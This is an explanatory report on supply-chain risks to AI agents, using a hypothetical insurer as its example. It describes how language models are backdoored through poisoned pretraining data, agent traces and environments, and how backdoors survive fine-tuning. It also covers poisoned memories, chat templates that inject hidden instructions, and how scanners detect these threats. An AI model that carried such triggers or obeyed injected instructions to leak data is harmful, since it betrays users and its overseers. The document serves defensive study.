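A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as a rule with two branches, where *x* is the input and *y* the output:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)      if x contains the trigger
           p_baseline(y | x)    otherwise
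```

In the insurer's agent, the first branch might approve any request whose letter contains a certain phrase, while the second handles all other letters correctly. No line of the program contains this "if", because training spreads it across millions or billions of numbers in the model. The insurer's control loop is the same code whether the model is clean or backdoored, so a developer could read all of it and not find the backdoor. Ordinary testing helps little, because a test shows the behaviour only if it includes the trigger.

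Microsoft (2026) distinguishes hidden rules that a model has learned from malicious code inside a model file, which runs when a program loads the model. Malware scanners can look for that code, but not for a learned rule, because it isn't code.

Attackers can influence a model's weights at several stages. Models get their general abilities from pretraining on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so an attacker can publish pages and hope that a developer collects them. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, and an attacker who supplies some of these can pair the trigger with a harmful response. An attacker who already has the weights can edit some of them directly or retrain the model, then offer the result for download.

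### How many poisoned documents pretraining takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

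The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a standard ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

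The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | the text before it) )
```

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

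Gibberish is fairly harmless. A letter containing the trigger might stop the insurer's agent from working, but it wouldn't expose a medical record or approve a claim. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to produce.

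Anthropic also argues that getting a particular page into a developer's dataset is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, and that anyone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer. The backdoor would also have to survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and the study didn't test whether it would.

Two smaller experiments tested other behaviours. In one, the researchers resumed the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The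 number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share for these behaviours too, although the figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish attack.

### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors that make an agent take a harmful action when it encounters a trigger. Developers often train a small, cheap model on recordings, or traces, of what a stronger agent saw and did during tasks. In a poisoned trace, the agent encounters the trigger, sends the user's private details to an outside server, and carries on with the task.

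The researchers tested agents in two simulated settings. In τ-Bench, an agent serves customers of a shop or airline by calling tools, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. They measured how often the agent performed the harmful action when the trigger was present and how often it completed the user's task.

Researchers added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones from the τ-Bench shop. Forty poisoned traces had no effect, and 80 produced the harmful action in 1% of tasks. With 100, attack success rose to 97%. The attack took more poisoned examples in WebArena, where 225 was the smallest number that had any effect and 454, about 1% of the data, raised attack success to 99.1%.

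The agents poisoned to leak data completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a team that monitored only task success would have no reason to investigate. When the researchers instead trained an agent to go to an attacker's website, the attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which would be much easier to notice.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) also fine-tuned agents to leak stored user information through ordinary tool calls when triggered.

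Boisvert and colleagues tried to filter the training data with four guardrail models, which check text for harmful content. On τ-Bench, the best one caught 7.8% of the poisoned traces but flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that shop tasks normally contain. The insurer would probably have the same problem, since nearly all its traces would include a patient's medical details.

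### Poisoning what the teacher agent reads

An attacker may not need access to the training data. In what Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The stronger agent follows them while recording its work, and the smaller model learns to do the same when it is trained on the recording. If the insurer trained a cheaper model on its agent's past cases, a single doctor's letter with hidden instructions could become a training example.

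The training data included 200 poisoned traces for τ-Bench and 1,242 for WebArena, where they made up 2.3% of the data. After training, the smaller models performed the harmful action in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and about 92% of WebArena tasks.

Ordinary prompt injection explains part of this, because the researchers showed the smaller models the same hidden instructions during the test. Before training, those instructions worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Training clearly made the models more vulnerable, but it's harder to say by how much in WebArena, where the untrained model completed only 0.6% of its tasks and may sometimes have tried to obey the attacker and failed.

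One guardrail found these traces more easily because they contained the attacker's instructions. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena traces and flagged no clean ones, but the remaining 31% would still be well over the 225 examples that had some effect in the earlier test. In τ-Bench, no guardrail caught more than 20.8% of the poisoned traces.

### What survives further training

A company that downloads a model usually fine-tunes it for its own work, but *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that fine-tuning often doesn't remove a backdoor. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, failed to remove the backdoors, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect.

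Boisvert and colleagues later found that backdoors in agents also persist after fine-tuning on clean data. In τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on as many as 5,000 clean examples. In WebArena, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original training data.

Half of the τ-Bench model's original training examples and a quarter of the WebArena model's were poisoned. Someone who publishes a model can choose such proportions, but a backdoor learned from a few poisoned examples might fade sooner. Only 70 of the clean τ-Bench examples came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use. A company with more training data for its own task might do better at removing the backdoor.

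Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, didn't remove the hidden behaviour either. Starting from a model trained on data that was 5% poisoned, three rounds raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared during this training, so nothing discouraged the harmful action.

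In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, though the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while teaching it to behave well, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. A company would have to apply such a method deliberately, since ordinary fine-tuning for medical letters wouldn't include it.

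### Poisoned search indexes and memories

An agent can pick up harmful behaviour from data without any change to its weights. The insurer's agent searches an index for similar past cases. A separate model converts each case into a list of numbers, the index finds the cases whose numbers are closest to those for the new letter, and the agent's program adds the text of those cases to the conversation. An attacker could add a false case and claim in it that the company always approves a certain treatment, which could influence every later request for that treatment.

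An agent's long-term memory works in a similar way, except that the agent writes some of the entries itself. Chu describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to put false records into an agent's memory. Its 98.2% success rate measures how often the records get into memory, not how often the agent later acts on them. Chu also cites an experiment in which planted memories changed how an agent carried out other tasks.

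A ready-made agent may come with an index or memories that its developer has already filled. The insurer could then inherit a false case before its agent has read any letters. Unlike weights, these entries are usually stored with readable text, and the insurer can delete a bad one without retraining. But a reviewer might have to read thousands of entries to find it, and a false case can look just like a genuine one.

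Natanzi and Tang recommend accepting documents only from approved sources, labelling each one with its source, and keeping different users' memories separate. Labels help the insurer delete everything from a source it no longer trusts, but they don't show that a document is true. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly warns that signatures and records of origin don't establish that a model behaves safely.

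Delayed effects are also difficult to test. An agent might store a false record from a letter in March and use it in June, when nobody remembers the source. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests for attacks that build up across sessions or stay dormant in the weights until triggered.

### Scanning open-weight models

A company that has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does this. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the hidden behaviour.

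The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and generates text with 510 different settings. Some of this text repeats training examples, trigger included. The scanner finds strings that recur and tries pieces of them as possible triggers. It scores each candidate *x* on a set of ordinary prompts *P*, and a low score is suspicious:

```
L(x) = average over p in P of
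       [ γ × attention(x, p) + δ × entropy(x, p) + ζ × divergence(x, p) ]
```

The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model's output becomes unusually predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model becomes unlikely to write its normal answer. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

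It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. The models it missed either didn't repeat the trigger clearly enough or had a trigger that scored too poorly to reach the final ten. Finding the exact trigger often wasn't necessary, because part of a trigger can activate a backdoor.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner's last step also checks only for repetitive answers or insecure code, so someone would have to write another check to catch an agent that leaks patient records through a tool call.

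The method depends heavily on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated samples was related to the trigger. This suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone will be harder to recover, although all the samples used the same settings, so the full scanner was not tested.

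#### Reading the change in the weights

When a supplier fine-tunes a model that the customer already trusts, the customer can compare the two versions. For *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a program that summarises the difference on one page, listing the words that the fine-tuning affects most. A language model then reads the page along with a description of what the supplier was supposed to change. The description matters because an unusual rule may be one the customer requested rather than an attack.

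Bulut's main backdoor made generated code contact a different web host. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. It missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character in a host name and all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that many developers share instead of a complete fine-tuned model.

A simpler check did better. It ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six example tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. With this list, the reviewing model caught 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The fine-tuned models all had only 270 million weights, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

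Two other detectors show how much false alarms can depend on the choice of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that found every backdoor tested, but flagged two of six clean models when their developers had used a lower learning rate. Correcting for the size of the weight change removed both false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in its first test, but also labelled all five clean ones "suspicious".

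Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a detector that monitors a fine-tuned model's internal activity and flags tasks that look unusual. It caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and 100% in WebArena. The researchers had calibrated it on somewhat different data. The insurer could cause the same problem by calibrating a detector on routine letters, then giving the agent a new type of case.

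| Method | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, trigger scanner | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 models |
| Bulut, summary of weights, full updates | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 models |
| Bulut, summary of weights, adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 models |
| Bulut, comparison of outputs, full updates | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 models |
| Bulut, comparison of outputs, adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 models |
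| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All tested | 2 of 6 models; 0 of 6 after correction |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 models |
| Watch the Weights, tested by Boisvert and colleagues | 100% of attacks | 97% and 100% of harmless tasks |

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem if backdoors are rare. Let *d* be the share of backdoored models that a method catches, *f* the share of clean models it flags, and *b* the share of all models that contain a backdoor:

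```
share of flagged models with a backdoor = d × b / [ d × b + f × (1 − b) ]
```

If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, then at Bulut's rates for the weight summary, only about 4% of flagged models would have one. Someone would have to investigate the other flagged models too.

Another approach is to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple probes of a model's internal activity did this with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. The probes may fail on other model families, or if an attacker trains a backdoor to evade them, according to the paper.

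### From planted backdoors to deployed agents

This research has found no confirmed case of an attacker's backdoored model in a deployed agent. Two of the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned came from Hugging Face, but both had the word "backdoor" in their names and used a known research trigger. Chu cites real attacks on agents, but these came through tools and the services around the agent, not through the model's weights.

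Bulut describes an audit in which two language models examined 103 public models that the auditors had not altered. One flagged two of the public models. The other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102, so the audit is of little use for estimating how common backdoors are.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for malicious packages. Security companies can inspect a hijacked package and find the code that steals keys, but a backdoored model may behave normally for years if nobody supplies the trigger. Attackers also have easier options. Whoever hijacked LiteLLM in March could collect working credentials within minutes, without training a model and waiting for somebody to use it in an agent.

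The experiments are probably better evidence of what is possible than of how often attacks would succeed. Researchers chose both the trigger and the harmful action, then made sure the trigger appeared during testing. A real attacker would have to get the trigger to the agent, and the agent would need a tool that could do harm. The insurer's agent meets both conditions, because anyone can send it a letter and it can approve payments.

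Most of the tested models were also much smaller and older than those in current commercial agents, so the results apply more directly to companies that download and fine-tune small models than to customers of the largest providers. Detection results may also not hold for other models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two published detectors on their own backdoored models, both detectors caught a smaller share than their developers had reported.

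A team that writes its own control loop is still exposed to hidden behaviour in the model it uses. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own code but called a provider's model, so they inherited whatever that model had learned. They also couldn't run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files, and had to rely on the provider's checks. A team that downloads an open-weight model can scan it, but must interpret the results itself.

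An in-house team has more control over indexes and memories. The insurer can start with an empty memory and build its index only from cases its clerks have checked. It would still need a model to convert those cases into numbers, and the one it uses for its index came from Hugging Face. Microsoft designed its scanner for models that generate text, so the scanner wouldn't cover this model.

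## Demonstrations on released products: templates, model files and copied code

A downloaded model includes its weights, settings, a template for formatting conversations and sometimes code. An attacker can tamper with the settings, template or code without training a backdoor into the model. Security researchers have shown that such tampering works on released products, and they have found related weaknesses in shared prompts and copied source code.

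A demonstration of this kind proves that an attack route exists in software people use, but it doesn't show how often attackers use it. Researchers have searched for real abuse in only a few cases.

### Shared prompts that redirect traffic

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring agents, includes a public library called the Prompt Hub. Some entries are ready-made agents with their own settings, such as the address of the server that receives requests to the model. Researchers at the security company Noma found that an attacker could publish an agent that sent these requests to the attacker's own server, a flaw they named AgentSmith (The Hacker News, 2025).

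Anyone who tried such an agent sent the attacker everything intended for the model provider, including the prompt, attached documents and the API key. The attacker's server could pass the request on to a real model and return the answer, so the user would notice nothing. If the user then copied the agent into a company's own account, the agent would keep sending data to the attacker, including every patient's letter in the insurer's case.

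Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain fixed it by November 6. LangChain also added a warning for users who copy an agent with a custom server address. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that neither company found evidence of attacks. That doesn't rule out attacks, because an intercepted request looks normal to the person who sent it.

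A closely related flaw affected the LangSmith SDK, which developers use to fetch prompts from the Hub at runtime. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) dates the disclosure to May 13, 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), the SDK applied the settings that came with a prompt as well as its text. A stranger's prompt could therefore change the server address and send the provider's key to the new address. If a developer had turned on a certain option, the prompt could also read the program's environment variables.

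The SDK now blocks public prompts unless the developer sets an option whose name begins with "dangerously". This check doesn't cover prompts from a company's own account, so anyone who steals the company's LangSmith key could still alter them. Malware like that in the hijacked LiteLLM releases collects such keys. OSV advises teams to review all prompts as they would code. OSV describes what an attacker could do with the flaw but reports no actual attack.

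The insurer's team copied its template from a public example as plain text, so the template can't change where the program sends its requests, though it could still contain a bad instruction.

### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

A model receives a conversation as one stream of text, so something has to mark which parts come from the developer, the user and the model. Open-weight models usually use a chat template for this, which is a small program that runs before every request. GGUF, a popular format for running models locally, packs the template and the weights into a single file. Volunteers make many of the GGUF files that people download, so it is normal for a stranger to republish a well-known model.

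Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what happens if the republisher changes the template and leaves the weights alone. Let *m* be the conversation and *T(m)* the text that the original template produces from it. The altered template *T′* adds a hidden instruction *π* when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase *τ*:

```
T′(m) = π + T(m)    if the latest user message contains τ
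        T(m)        otherwise
```

This has the same two branches as a backdoor trained into weights, but the condition is written in readable text. The instruction goes at the start of the model's input, before the developer's instructions, where models are trained to give it the most authority. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar method that can place the instruction before either the developer's prompt or the user's message. Filters that check incoming messages don't catch the instruction because the template adds it after the check.

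The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger. If the insurer switched to a downloaded model, the trigger could be a phrase that doctors write every day, such as "medically necessary".

#### Results on models and agents

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one test, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions with plausible errors. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, and changed by less than two percentage points when it was absent. Three of the models gave similar results in four programs for running models.

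The researchers also altered the template of a model used by browser-use, an open-source agent that operates websites. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent a fictional customer's card details to their server, then completed the purchase normally. Another altered template made OpenHands, a coding agent, add a link to an outside script to the web applications it built. The researchers did not modify either agent's code.

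Larger tests gave more varied results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most cases where the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning covered only the user's task or ran out of space before it finished, so the low figure doesn't seem to come from refusals.

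Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, as might be expected, since they check tool results and documents for hidden instructions and the template's instruction is in neither. One defence reduced the attack's success with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on a second benchmark, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, though they say they haven't established the cause. The models in their agent tests had at most 20 billion weights. A stronger model might refuse an instruction to steal card details because it looks suspicious, or might follow it more reliably, and these experiments can't show which.

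#### Who is responsible for checking templates

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning. The scanners look for malicious code, but the altered template contains only ordinary formatting logic and an English sentence. An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let templates run code on the user's computer. Developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do, but templates can still add text.

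Looking at the model's web page may not help either. Fogel (2025) reported in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that Hugging Face displays only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often contain the same model in several sizes, so an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and an altered one in the rest.

Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability and that it planned no immediate change. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Fogel and colleagues disclosed their later results to both companies, and again neither committed to a fix.

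A company can protect itself by extracting the template from the file and comparing it with the one the model's original developer published. This works best for teams that use standard templates. Many companies customise theirs and would get a false alarm each time. Customers who call a provider's API have no template to check, since the provider formats the conversation.

#### A search for altered templates

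In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, who works on security at Splunk, looked for altered templates on Hugging Face using data from January 2026. Hodgkinson collected the embedded information from about 156,000 GGUF files and narrowed it to roughly 50 unique templates worth reading. None was malicious. Some differed from the template shown on the model's page, but only in style or because the publisher had adapted them for different software. Hodgkinson concluded that the attack was "plausible but currently unexploited".

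Hodgkinson's scan is the best available evidence on how often attackers use chat templates, but it may have missed some altered templates. Hugging Face listed about 157,000 GGUF models at the time, so the scan covered roughly one file per model. By April, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, or about ten per repository. If Hodgkinson scanned only one file from most repositories, he could have missed an altered template that an attacker hid in a later file. Fogel and colleagues also found 3,130 distinct templates, far more than the 50 Hodgkinson read.

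### Model files that run code

Python programs have long saved models with pickle, a format that stores an object as a small program for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs that program, so an attacker who wrote the file can run code on the computer that opens it, with the same access as a hijacked package.

Hugging Face developed safetensors to avoid this. A safetensors file contains only the weights and descriptive data, with no program to run. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced in April that the format had moved to the foundation that hosts PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. PyTorch still supports pickle-based files, but by default it loads only the weights from them.

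#### Safe weights with unsafe settings

Safetensors protects a program when it loads a model's weights. The program also has to read settings that describe how to assemble the model, and developers can reintroduce the risk at that step. Unit 42 found this problem in three libraries: NeMo from NVIDIA, uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from Apple and a Swiss university. uni2TS and FlexTok had it even though they load only safetensors files.

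All three libraries passed a model's settings to Hydra, a library that builds the components named in them. Hydra accepts the name of any function, including Python's own functions for executing code, and the three libraries didn't restrict which names it could receive. A model's publisher could name one of those functions in the settings and supply code for it to run. The developers fixed the libraries in 2025 by allowing only approved names. Unit 42 had found no malicious model files using the flaws by December 2025.

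Hugging Face's Transformers, the most widely used library for loading models, had a similar problem. Some models come with their own Python code, which Transformers is meant to run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how a private setting in a model's configuration file could bypass this check. The setting could name another repository, and Transformers would download and run code from it without the user's permission.

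The insurer's search index could have exposed it to an attack, because the model that converts cases into numbers came from Hugging Face. Code in a malicious version of that model could have read the keys to the claims system while the model loaded, even though the model isn't used to choose actions.

Transformers contained the flaw from August 29, 2025 until March 4, 2026, when Hugging Face released a fix nine days after Pluto Security's report. The release notes mentioned the fix only among routine changes. The public CVE entry appeared 81 days later, and until then a scanner that relied on CVEs couldn't flag the vulnerable versions. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

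Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but far fewer computers were at risk. The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that period. Pluto Security argues that computers with kernels installed were often the more valuable targets, because the package is common on servers that run models with graphics processors.

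#### The same refusal, bypassed again

Other disclosures in 2026 show that this was not an isolated mistake:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* covers a second flaw in Transformers. When a user loaded one type of image-matching model, the model's own configuration could replace the user's refusal with permission.
- OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* covers vLLM, a program that runs models on servers. Two of its files always allowed outside code, whatever the user had chosen. Developers had already repaired the same kind of problem twice elsewhere in vLLM.
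- OSV's *CVE-2026-86169* (2026) covers Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning models. Before version 0.19.0, leaving the setting blank skipped the check that should have blocked outside code.

Pluto Security recommends treating any model load as if it ran code, regardless of the safety settings. That seems sensible, because developers have often closed one path to code execution while missing another.

Real attackers have used Hugging Face, though with a cruder method. In 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which contained a program that stole browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Pluto Security, the repository reached the top of the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The attack didn't use any of the loading flaws. Users had to run a script themselves, so there were probably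 fewer victims than downloads.

### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

Flaws can also spread through copied code, which usually doesn't appear in a dependency list. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes the best-documented example among AI products, a flaw in inference servers, which run a model and answer requests from agents and other programs. The Hacker News (2025) covered the flaw in November.

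Large models often run across several processes or machines that have to exchange data, and many inference servers handle this with a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpacks it with pickle. This is reasonable if only trusted programs can send messages, but if the server accepts messages from the network without checking the sender, anyone who can reach it can run code on it.

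The mistake passed through three projects:

1. vLLM's developers used the convenient function on a network connection that didn't check who was sending.
2. SGLang's developers copied a file from vLLM, including the unsafe line. The file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".
3. Modular's developers borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang for their Max Server, which then had the flaw too.

The file in step 2 became part of SGLang's own source code. In May 2025, vLLM's flaw received a CVE entry that named vLLM. Scanners could use the entry to flag vLLM, but it gave them no basis for flagging the copy in SGLang. Updating vLLM didn't fix the copy either. Somebody had to notice the comment or recognise the unsafe pattern, then persuade SGLang's developers to fix it.

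Oligo Security found the same pattern in three other products:

| Product | Documented copying | CVE | Repair, as Oligo Security reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | No | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | No | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | No | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a check that messages are authentic |
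| SGLang | From vLLM | None | Incomplete |
| Modular Max Server | From vLLM and SGLang | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with another data format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No | None | None |

The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others, but there is evidence of copying only in the chain from vLLM to SGLang and Modular. Developers at Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft may have made the same choice independently, since they all had the same convenient function and its documentation gave little warning. Oligo Security adds that code-writing models tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones. A developer could therefore reproduce the flaw without knowingly copying anything.

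An attacker who controls an inference server can read the prompts that pass through it and try to reach other machines on the network. For an agent like the insurer's, those prompts would contain medical records. Oligo Security recorded successful attacks on its own copies of TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers. Many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle, so these connections were not necessarily all vulnerable. Oligo Security, which sells software that detects such attacks, described no case of an attacker exploiting these flaws.

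### Shared configuration files for coding agents

Developers also copy the files that guide their coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. These files contain plain-language rules about a project, which the agent reads before it edits code or runs commands. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 configuration files from 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After an adjustment for repositories that were themselves copies, 10.1% were exact duplicates of files in unrelated projects.

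About 75% of the pairs of identical files crossed organisational boundaries. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of duplicates came from outside, because counting pairs gives popular templates a lot of weight. One file in 40 repositories produces 780 pairs. Madatha also found that 58% of configuration files had only one recorded version, though many were too new to have needed a change.

This shows that a harmful instruction could spread between companies in the same way as the unsafe line in vLLM, or the dependency list that one author copied into 40 ClawHub skills. Madatha measured copying, not attacks, so it doesn't show that anyone has spread one. Madatha also built a system for managing these files, and so has an interest in the problem. Fogel mentions a Pillar Security finding called the "Rules File Backdoor", which concerns the same type of file.

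If the insurer's developers copied a configuration file for their coding agent, a bad rule in it could affect the code that the coding agent writes for the claims agent, even though the claims agent wouldn't read the file. For example, the rule might recommend an unsafe way to open PDFs. If the file's original author later corrected the rule, the insurer's copy would stay as it was.

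## Does writing the code in-house lower the risk?

A team that writes a function itself can't receive a hijacked release of the package it would otherwise have installed, but it has to get the function right and maintain it. Language models have made writing such functions much easier, so developers now have this choice for far more of their dependencies.

### Karpathy's argument

On March 24, 2026, the day of the first LiteLLM attack, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and used to lead AI at Tesla, posted a warning on X that began "Software horror". The opening of the post, reproduced in King of Computer Media's *Karpathy Issues Stern Warning* (2026), lists the keys and passwords that an ordinary installation of LiteLLM could expose.

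The newsletter *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* quotes Karpathy calling such attacks "basically the scariest thing imaginable in modern software", because any installation might bring in a poisoned package from deep in the dependency tree. He suggested using a language model to "yoink" simple functionality, which means reproducing the few functions a program needs instead of importing a whole library. Rhodes, in *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, stresses that the logic has to be simple enough to write inline, such as reading a configuration file or calling a web address.

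Karpathy already preferred this style before the attack. gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026), a commentary from February, quotes him on writing "bacterial code" that is self-contained and easy to copy from one project to another. It also attributes to him the claim "Libraries are over, LLMs are the new compiler", which is much broader and harder to defend than his advice in March.

### The attack on Mistral's package

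In May 2026, attackers hijacked `mistralai`, Mistral AI's Python package for calling its models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces this to a self-spreading program, or worm, from another compromised project, TanStack. Mistral's investigation found that an affected developer's device was involved. The malicious Python release stayed on PyPI for about three hours on May 12. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the release matched nothing in Mistral's public code and bypassed the company's normal release process.

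The attack on Mistral's `mistralai` package did not affect LiteLLM, which supports Mistral's models but had never used the package. LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's API with httpx, a general library for web requests, as it does for other providers. The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and API keys, but it ran only when a Linux program imported `mistralai`, which LiteLLM never did.

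This is a good example of what Karpathy recommended. A request to a model provider takes little code, and writing that code in-house removed a package that turned out to be dangerous. But LiteLLM still depended on httpx, so it had replaced the separate provider packages with one shared package. A developer who installed LiteLLM to avoid the provider packages would have been exposed in March and October but safe in May.

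### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the insurer's agent uses 200 packages, including transitive ones, and each has a 0.05% chance per year of a hijacking that reaches the insurer. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the second. The chance that one package gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of *n* packages doesn't is:

```
risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

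200 packages:  1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5%
 20 packages:  1 − 0.9995^20  ≈ 1.0%
```

Replacing 180 packages with the insurer's own code would lower the yearly risk by about 8.5 percentage points. The insurer would be worse off if the new code added more than that in equally costly risk. The break-even point is just under 0.05 percentage points per replacement, so each rewritten function has to be about as safe as the package it replaces.

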